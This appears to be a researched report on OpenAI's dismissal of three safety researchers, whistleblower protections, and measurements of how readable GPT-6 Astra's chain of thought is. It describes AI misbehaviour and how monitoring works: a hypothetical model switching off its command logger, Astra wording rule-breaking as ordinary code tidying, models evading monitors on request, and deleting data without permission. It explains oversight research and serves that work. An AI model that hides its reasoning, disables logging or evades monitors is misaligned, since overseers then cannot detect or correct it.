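No outside review had tested either side's account by 11 October, according to the reports that Bot Mutiny drew on. A news search for a later lawsuit or formal complaint by the researchers found only articles from 8 to 11 October. The dispute could still have gone to a confidential settlement or private arbitration, which are common in employment disputes and may never reach the press. The articles from that week report no reply from the Safety and Security Committee or the other two bodies the researchers had written to. The committee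 could presumably ask to see the findings without a lawsuit.

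## What staff and former staff say about raising concerns

The letter asked for a public assurance that staff may raise concerns internally and externally, for clear rules on outside contact, and for wide circulation among staff. OpenAI gave part of the assurance within a day of the letter's publication, but clear rules on outside contact are harder to find.

### The assurance and the missing rules

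In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included open dialogue, NPR reports. Together with its claim that it does not fire people for raising concerns, this is a public assurance of sorts. But the passages quoted in the press do not mention raising concerns externally, the half of the request that mattered most after the firings. OpenAI also wrote that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", ABC News reports. An employee reading this would know that OpenAI welcomes concerns, but not whether they would lose the company's trust by calling someone at METR.

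A news search found no published rules on staff contact with outside evaluators. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described how staff may work with those evaluators as disputed. OpenAI may have given its staff rules privately, and its November agreements with four assessors restrict what those assessors may publish from talks with employees. The company could easily publish general rules on who may speak to an evaluator, on which subjects, and who clears documents, without revealing anything about the three dismissals.

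The request to circulate the letter soon stopped mattering, because from 8 October anyone could download it.

### The oversight bodies

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the three bodies that received the letter answered it. Any of them could have written back privately or started an inquiry without announcing it.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks whether OpenAI keeps its promises to state regulators, quotes this testimony in a September report and calls it encouraging.

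The same report gives reasons to doubt the committee could investigate a complaint like this one. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. A complaint about the company's management therefore goes to a committee whose members, except for Kolter, also direct the company. The committee would probably have to ask that same management for the documents.

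The committee might also regard the matter as outside its job. Its approval right covers company actions relating to "safety and security", but OpenAI has never publicly explained what that phrase includes. Firing three safety researchers is a personnel decision, but it also affects who monitors the models and who talks to auditors, so the committee could reasonably see it as either inside or outside its job.

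### The Preparedness team

Staff who worry about a model usually talk to colleagues first, and OpenAI had recently changed which colleagues they could go to. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company called the change streamlining. On 18 August a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team.

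Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says that these research leaders all report to its head of safety. TNW objected that no single team now has the whole picture, but it also gave the argument for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may get a faster response.

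The new arrangement could work well for an employee whose warning is clearly about cyber risk. It is less obvious where to take a problem that spans several areas, such as agents that hide their messages from the people supervising them. Reporting everything to one head of safety partly solves this. But Korbak says the head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him, so some of his former colleagues may hesitate to raise concerns with that person.

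### The claim of a chilling effect

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that, "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI". Wang wrote on X that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. She warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

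By then none of the three worked at OpenAI, so they could know about the mood there only from people who still did. They quote none of these people, even anonymously, and do not say how many they had heard from. At least a few employees evidently still dared to talk to them, though those employees may have admitted in the same conversations that they were afraid.

The researchers are more convincing on why fear would spread. Employees who know exactly what a colleague did wrong can avoid doing the same, but if they know only that he talked to METR and then lost his job, they have to guess, and the safest choice is to keep away from METR. This would happen even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals but kept those reasons secret.

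OpenAI has faced similar complaints before. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. The letter, by contrast, describes an open culture that lasted until the end of September 2026. Both accounts could be right, because a company may let researchers argue freely among themselves and with trusted outsiders while restricting what they publish. The culture may also have improved after Kokotajlo left, or differed from team to team.

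There is little public evidence from people who still work at OpenAI. Forlini reports a debate on social media and "inside the walls of OpenAI", but only in general terms, and the coverage names few, if any, employees who openly defended or criticised the firings. Hundreds of employees signed the July petition on pacing AI development, but signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being alone in defending three people, and it requires only an opinion about AI. Taking a side on the firings requires judging facts that OpenAI has not released, so employees might say nothing even if they are not afraid to speak.

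### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had a different complaint. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October, two days after the news of the firings, he published an essay in The Atlantic. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thinks AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He wanted the rigour people expect of a nuclear plant.

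Robinson criticises OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response, which the company calls iterative deployment. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's coverage. He gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. The approach is sensible for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, because the company can correct it the next week, but much less sensible if one failure could do irreversible damage.

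OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This may well be true, but it hardly answers him, because a company that learns by trial and error would do the same.

TechCrunch reported no connection between Robinson's resignation and the three dismissals, and his essay is weak evidence that staff were afraid to speak. If Robinson is right, staff could report problems freely and the launch schedule would still leave no time to fix them. OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't punish people for raising concerns would then do little for safety, even if the company kept it perfectly.

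### How far such testimony goes

One honest account is enough to show that somebody was afraid or that a manager said a particular thing. It is weak evidence of how many others feel the same way, because the people who speak publicly are not a random sample. Those who lost their jobs or resigned in protest have a reason to speak and less to lose, while people who are content rarely say so publicly and the most frightened keep quiet.

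Suppose 100 people work on safety at a company, and none of them will criticise it publicly while they work there. Three leave and tell reporters about a climate of fear. Newspapers would print the same three accounts whether 10 of the 100 were afraid to raise concerns or 60 were, and the other 97 would say nothing either way. An outsider would be wrong to take the three as typical if 10 were afraid, and badly wrong to dismiss them as disgruntled if 60 were.

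An anonymous survey run by an outside organisation would be much better evidence, especially if the company had run the same survey before the firings. Embedded assessors could also record how many employees they ask to speak with and how many refuse. OpenAI has published neither kind of figure, so the chilling effect remains plausible but its size is unknown.

### What California law protects

An employee who doubts the company's assurances has legal protection, but only for some kinds of disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. Its whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes most of OpenAI's safety researchers. A recruiter or salesperson who came across evidence of such a risk would not be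 covered, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may take information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's rules for AI companies or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

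A hypothetical engineer at a large AI company in California tests how well the company contains its agents. In 4 of 200 long trials, an unreleased model switched off the program that records its commands. The company plans to deploy the model on its internal network next week, and she believes it could escape and carry out a major cyberattack.

If she shows the logs to her manager, SB 53 protects her even if she is mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable. If the company fires her a month later, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a demanding standard, but the law doesn't require her manager to delay the launch.

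She could also write to the attorney general, and no confidentiality agreement could lawfully stop her. The attorney general, unlike her manager, can seek penalties from the company. But the office may need time to find someone who understands the logs, and she has a week.

The third possible recipient is an outside evaluator who works two desks away under a contract with the company. He has seen similar behaviour in other models and could tell her that afternoon whether the four trials reveal a serious problem or a harmless bug. But SB 53 would not protect her for telling him, and the company could fire her for disclosing confidential information unless its own rules allowed the conversation. If she had also told her manager, the company would say it fired her for telling the evaluator, and she would have to show that her report to her manager was part of the reason.

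Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a little too strong, because an employee can lawfully go to the attorney general without the company's permission. The claim is closer to the truth for evaluators, who depend on the company for access.

The engineer would be in a weaker position if she had found only that a new design made the model's reasoning harder to read. This was the researchers' main technical worry, but it is hard to present as a specific and substantial danger before anything has gone wrong. She might do better to argue that the company had broken its own published safety framework, since SB 53 penalises that too. OpenAI's relevant document is the Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain considers a weaker version of the company's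 older Preparedness Framework. The newer framework applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, and it says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. An OpenAI employee who saw the company quietly drop an outside evaluator would struggle to find a breach to report.

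## Measurements of how readable the models' reasoning is

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about five weeks before its research manager told staff that monitorability was extremely important. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that week that the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder to monitor (Mills, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Three days after the release, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

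Pachocki explained that since its first reasoning models, OpenAI has tried to reward models for their results and leave their reasoning alone, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. But models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone. He added that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that improvements in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text) have made them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

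These admissions are fairly credible because a company gains little commercially by announcing that it can see less of what its best product is doing. OpenAI had also partly committed itself to making them. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that the 2025 position paper with Pachocki's name on it had asked developers to report such changes.

### The dispute over Astra's architecture

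The argument about the cause began before the release. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed part of Astra's better performance to a new technique and reported that it would also make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that the technique is called recurrent depth and that models using it are called looped transformers.

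An ordinary language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, writes the next token, and adds it to the text it uses as input. A looped model sends each token through some of those layers several times before writing the next one. For example, a 60-layer model that runs a block of 20 layers four times does 120 layers' worth of calculation per token, and the results pass from one run of the block to the next as numbers that people cannot read. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, so companies have a strong reason to want them.

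Ordinary models also do unwritten computation between one token and the next, so looped models differ from them only in degree. A few extra passes may change little, but with enough of them, a model could do internally the reasoning it used to write out.

OpenAI's answer depended on Astra's reasoning remaining readable. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote on X that monitoring might well become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and promised more details of the design later. OpenAI told Mills that Astra's thinking had not moved into a hidden layer. The company said that the model wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional.

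OpenAI and its critics disagreed about less than the headlines suggested. By these accounts, Astra uses some looping and writes down less of its reasoning, but OpenAI disputed that the looping had caused the change.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument directly to Pachocki and asked him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked for similar coordination five weeks later.

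### How monitorability becomes a score

A standard of that kind needs a measurement. OpenAI's comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. One model performs a task, a second model (the monitor) answers a question about what the first one did, and a grader with independent evidence decides whether the monitor was right. The system card describes three types of test:

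- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to say whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that yields only to certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can reliably measure something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. The monitor has to predict it.

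The monitor sees the original task along with only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI uses the version with everything to monitor Astra in practice, but the version with only the chain of thought comes closest to what the fired researchers asked about.

The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. Four invented monitors read its reasoning:

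| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged, out of 100 | Honest runs flagged, out of 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 10 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Suspicious | 90 | 20 | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| Flags every run | 100 | 100 | 1.00 × 0.00 = 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

Because the score is calculated by multiplication, a monitor that catches all cheating by flagging every case gets a low score. If a new model mentioned its cheating less often and the careful monitor caught only 60 of the 100 cases, with the same 10 false alarms, the score would fall to 0.54.

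The careful and suspicious monitors have the same score, but the suspicious one would give a security team more false alarms to check. Real misbehaviour is much rarer than in this test. If 100 runs out of 100,000 involved cheating, the careful monitor would catch 80 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, while the suspicious one would catch 90 and raise 19,980. The score is a decent measure of how much evidence the text contains, but it doesn't measure whether a monitoring system would be usable at a company.

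The results also depend on the model used as the monitor. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model it compared Astra with. Sol may interpret its own style of reasoning more accurately than Astra's, in which case part of the gap would come from the choice of monitor. A more capable monitor might also detect hints that Sol missed.

Outsiders can check some of this. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the code for calculating the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. But outsiders need a model's raw chain of thought to use them, and OpenAI has hidden that text from customers since its first reasoning model. Pachocki writes that the main reason is to avoid pressure to make it look good. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, saw Astra's chain of thought on only two days and never saw Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with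 the older GPT-5.5 instead.

### Astra's results

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, so OpenAI compared Astra and Sol at different lengths of reasoning. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains of thought grew longer. OpenAI attributes most of the overall difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often leave out or weaken the evidence the monitor needs and are sometimes empty or nearly empty.

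This comparison is useful for finding the cause, but it makes Astra look better than it does in normal use. When both models are set to medium effort, Astra produces a much shorter text than Sol, and it scored lower in almost every test.

In two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. One of these tests used health questions, to which OpenAI's researchers added a patient's opinion to see whether it would sway the answers. The opinion did sway them, but Astra justified its answers in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the patient, so the monitor had difficulty detecting the influence.

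In programming tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a rule, the gap largely closed at longer lengths but remained at shorter ones. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's threshold for treating reasoning as suspicious, and partly to Astra's wording. Sol's reasoning tended to be open about getting around the constraint, while Astra's often described the same trick as ordinary tidying of the code. Astra's reasoning therefore contains fewer explicit admissions, though OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

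The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI warns that some of this improvement came from flaws in the tests. The monitor that saw everything still did worse on Astra at most lengths, so the clearer actions did not make up for the less informative reasoning.

OpenAI defended the release by arguing that Astra behaves better than Sol, even if it is harder to monitor. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with each model. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

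The monitor may have produced fewer flags for Astra partly because it missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the two models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have had to catch Astra's offences less than half as reliably as Sol's, and many serious offences are visible in the actions alone. Still, the 53 per cent reduction is an estimate from a monitor that OpenAI had just reported to be less sensitive to Astra.

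### What models can do without writing it down

On 10 November, a month after the letter appeared, OpenAI published a broader study on the letter's subject, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Korbak is among its authors, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI, and Pachocki was one of the advisers.

The study covers four influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote. It uses two abilities as proxies for monitorability, which it does not measure directly. The first is how well a model solves problems without any chain of thought, which matters because a monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never had to write. The second is controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. A model that can rewrite its reasoning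 on request might also be able to present a misleading version of it.

Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The paper calls both proxies imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

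The system card reports how quickly controllability rose. OpenAI took standard exam questions and added an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. It compared only chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, because longer ones are harder to control. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of the chains of thought compared, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent.

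In March, OpenAI had called the low scores of earlier models good news for monitoring, and had found that controllability fell quickly with more training after pretraining. With Astra, the company's flagship model in the autumn, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. This change is a reason to be cautious about any forecast in this area, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

Outside researchers have measured the other proxy. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, wrote on the day of Astra's release that it seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later quantified this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. Its researchers gave models mathematical problems, stopped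 them from writing any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it.

Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before reached about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of other work. But an almost sevenfold increase is too large to dismiss as noise, and OpenAI's own tests showed the same trend. The company said in September that it had no plans to offer customers a version of Astra with the reasoning switched off.

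AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to. Both OpenAI and AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at evading monitors when researchers tell them to.

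*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The tests included models from other companies, among them Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

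Neither proxy shows that a model is hiding anything. A model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning may still do so, just as a person who can do long division in their head may still write out the steps when someone wants to check them. The proxies show that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning, which is worrying because the direct tests show that it also writes out less of it.

### The perplexity data

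In late November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026) released the company's internal figures for how well its models predict text and proposed that AI companies use such figures as a common basis for safety standards.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

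log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower log-perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. If a model gives the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 at three successive positions, the natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22. They add up to −2.30 and average −0.77, so the log-perplexity is 0.77.

OpenAI ran this test on its base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but none of the later stages. Each one predicted the same text, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Raschka describes this text as computer code. The series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and the last column below converts each one into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave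 to the correct token:

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki connects each step with abilities that earlier models lacked, though the differences look small. He also points to a steep acceleration in 2026 and thinks many further advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

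These numbers come from models predicting text they didn't write. Nobody scored the models' chains of thought, so the numbers don't measure how readable their reasoning is. The data matter here because OpenAI's November study found a link between better prediction and reasoning without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gathers further evidence of this link and argues that every leading AI company should publish the relationship for its own models. Successive models also differ in size, data and design, so a correlation across them cannot show how much of the change comes from prediction alone. But the mechanism is plausible, because a model that predicts text better has to do more of its reasoning before it writes anything.

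*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki concedes several weaknesses in perplexity as a shared safety measure. Companies use different test texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Nobody knows the limit on how predictable the text can be, and near that limit a tiny improvement might mean a large jump in intelligence. Later training and chains of thought can also make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. This last weakness is serious for monitoring because controllability rose in Astra during the kind of later training that perplexity doesn't reflect.

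The trend also creates a problem for anyone who fully agrees with the letter. If better pretraining is enough to make models less dependent on written reasoning, then almost every stronger base model will be harder to monitor unless the company finds a way to compensate. Read strictly, the recommendation comes close to a request to stop building smarter models until other methods of oversight are ready.

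Pachocki has proposed something similar, provided that companies do it together. 杨 reports that he wants them to agree on ceilings, defined partly by perplexity, and to pass each one only after reaching a specific safety milestone, such as a new generation of monitoring tools. The ceilings would supply a number, which the letter lacked, but they would limit intelligence and only indirectly limit the loss of readability.

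### Training drift and deliberate redesign

The letter's request covers both kinds of loss, but the distinction matters for judging OpenAI. A company chooses whether to adopt a new architecture. If its models' reasoning drifts towards being less readable as they improve, the company has a research problem, though it also decides whether to keep training and releasing them.

OpenAI's denials about architecture are narrow. In the system card, it wrote that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the rise in controllability. It did not say the same about Astra's ability to reason without writing, and in its own study two months later it named some architectural changes as a cause of that ability. Pachocki's remark on X can still be true, because better pretraining would make monitoring harder even without looped models. But his remark leaves open whether looping also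 made Astra harder to monitor.

The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without loops and compare the scores. Only OpenAI could do this for Astra, so outsiders have to study smaller models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests two looped models called Ouro on eight tasks, measuring monitorability at different numbers of passes. When the number of passes rose from four to eight, the changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in the length of the written reasoning or in how often the models succeeded. On most tasks the length stayed fairly stable.

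This is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, since most of Astra's loss came from shorter text and extra passes did not generally shorten Ouro's. The evidence is weak because Ouro is a different kind of system from a frontier model, and Astra's habits came from training in which the loops may have made long reasoning unnecessary. The same result is also a reason for caution about looped models in general, because a chain of thought can stay as long as before while its value to a monitor changes.

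Drift has more possible causes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 paper, adds badly chosen training rewards to several causes that earlier researchers had identified. Those include penalties for what a monitor finds in the reasoning and accidental leaks of the reasoning into the material that a grader sees. Training that polishes a model's answers may also change its reasoning, because the same network writes both. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's reasoning was not directly graded to any significant extent, which would rule out the simplest of these explanations but not the indirect ones. In September, OpenAI was still investigating why controllability had risen.

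Some drift may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because earlier training had taught the model to hide things from them, and monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. But it does reward the reasoning directly, which OpenAI has tried to avoid since its first reasoning models, and success on three deliberately damaged test models is weak evidence that it would work on Astra.

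OpenAI wrote in the system card that it is looking at training of this general kind, and at monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. It also wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. This condition applies whatever the cause of the degradation, including pretraining. Unlike the letter, the condition allows monitoring to get worse up to a limit, and the system card gives no figure for that limit.

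## Public promises to outside evaluators, September and October 2026

OpenAI has not published its limit on the loss of monitoring, so only someone with access to its internal tests could tell how close its models are to that limit. Altman publicly promised outsiders such access on 12 September, almost a month before the researchers' letter. OpenAI then described the plan twice more, in different words, before announcing any agreement.

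### Anthropic's pledge and Altman's reply

Altman was replying to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. That day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had proposed a three-step plan for slowing the development of AI. In the first step, each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. The second and third steps require cooperation between companies and then between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei asked governments to make other companies do the same.

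*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison fits the daily work but not the evaluators' authority. Anthropic's evaluators would be there at its invitation, whereas a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, and a bank that dislikes the findings can't remove the supervisor.

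Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings.

OpenAI was also under political pressure. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter accusing the company of taking steps to limit independent accountability. The letter asked whether OpenAI had restricted any information while METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, and gave the company until 24 September to answer. Altman therefore had two good reasons to promise openness that week, whether or not he believed outside evaluators would make his models safer.

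His promise went well beyond OpenAI's existing practice. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, OpenAI wrote that METR and Apollo Research had been able to use its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5, where they needed them to look for deception or deliberate underperformance. This access was valuable, but it was limited to evidence about particular models. An evaluator with a desk and a badge could also notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

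"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because employees' access varies. A recruiter at OpenAI probably can't open the training data that a researcher can. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk-assessment teams is more useful, since an evaluator can ask what those teams see and demand the same. The right to publish also goes beyond what employees normally have. An evaluator with only an employee's rights would have to keep most of what they learned confidential, and could lose access as quickly as Korbak did.

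### The document of 22 September

Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training and evaluation, not only before launch. This was an improvement, because a problem in training is easier to correct before the company has built a product on the model. The plan was otherwise vaguer than before. Constantin reports that OpenAI named no partner, set no access terms and gave no date. Altman had promised evaluators desks, but OpenAI now said they might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. The company was in talks with several groups, including METR and Redwood Research, though Redwood was not among the four assessors it announced in November.

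Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, wrote the document behind the announcement. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she wants assessors to have enough access to question OpenAI's assumptions, find dangers it has overlooked and judge for themselves whether its safeguards work. The document sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work.

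The first area is OpenAI's safety cases, its structured arguments about risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception, cheating or getting around restrictions. These are the right questions after the Hugging Face incident. But six days later OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so at first assessors would often be judging incomplete documents. They could still usefully point out what was missing.

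The second area is a model's safeguards. Assessors would test whether they withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past them) and stop the model from giving people dangerous new abilities in hacking or biology. Assessors would have grey box access, meaning they would know some but not all of how the system works. This is more access than a customer has, but probably less than an OpenAI engineer who maintains the safeguards has. OpenAI also wanted authorised, realistic tests of how agents interact with access controls, sandboxes and detection systems.

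OpenAI expected several assessors to divide this work by expertise. A specialist in biology will usually test a biological safeguard better than a generalist. But this division has the same weakness that critics saw in the breakup of the Preparedness team. Each assessor could do an excellent job and still miss a danger created by a flawed training method and a weak monitor together, unless someone is responsible for combining their findings.

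Constantin reports that OpenAI listed independence mechanisms, scientific rigour, security practices and clear responsibilities as its priorities for the work. Under the seven principles, a company also gets time to fix what assessors find before they publish, and can request redactions.

### Time to fix a problem before publication

The rule about time for repairs resembles a common practice in computer security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days.

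For example, an assessor might discover that a company's monitor does not record commands that agents send through a certain file-sharing tool. If the assessor published this at once, attackers would learn how to avoid the monitor, and future models might too if the report ended up in their training data. If the company repaired the monitor in three weeks and the assessor published in the fourth, the public would lose almost nothing by waiting.

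The same assessor might instead discover that the company started a training run without a test that its own safety case required. Publishing this would not help attackers, and the company does not need secrecy to run the missing test. If the company has 60 days to respond before publication and the run finishes on day 40, the public learns about the omission only after the model has been trained.

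The rule delaying publication is sensible for technical weaknesses but can do harm when the finding concerns the company's conduct. It also matters who decides when the delay ends. In computer security, the threat of publication on a known date gives a product's maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. A company that can extend the delay until it is satisfied with its own repair has much less reason to hurry, and can keep an embarrassing finding private for a long time without ever refusing publication.

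Redactions raise a similar problem. An assessor may have to leave out a password or the details of a training method, but if a report loses most of its evidence, readers have to take its conclusions on trust. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 13 October 2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. That makes Altman's unqualified "right to publish" look like an opening position in a negotiation. It also suggests that Anthropic found it harder to put its promise to give up editorial control into a contract than to make it in an essay.

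### Outsiders ask for terms

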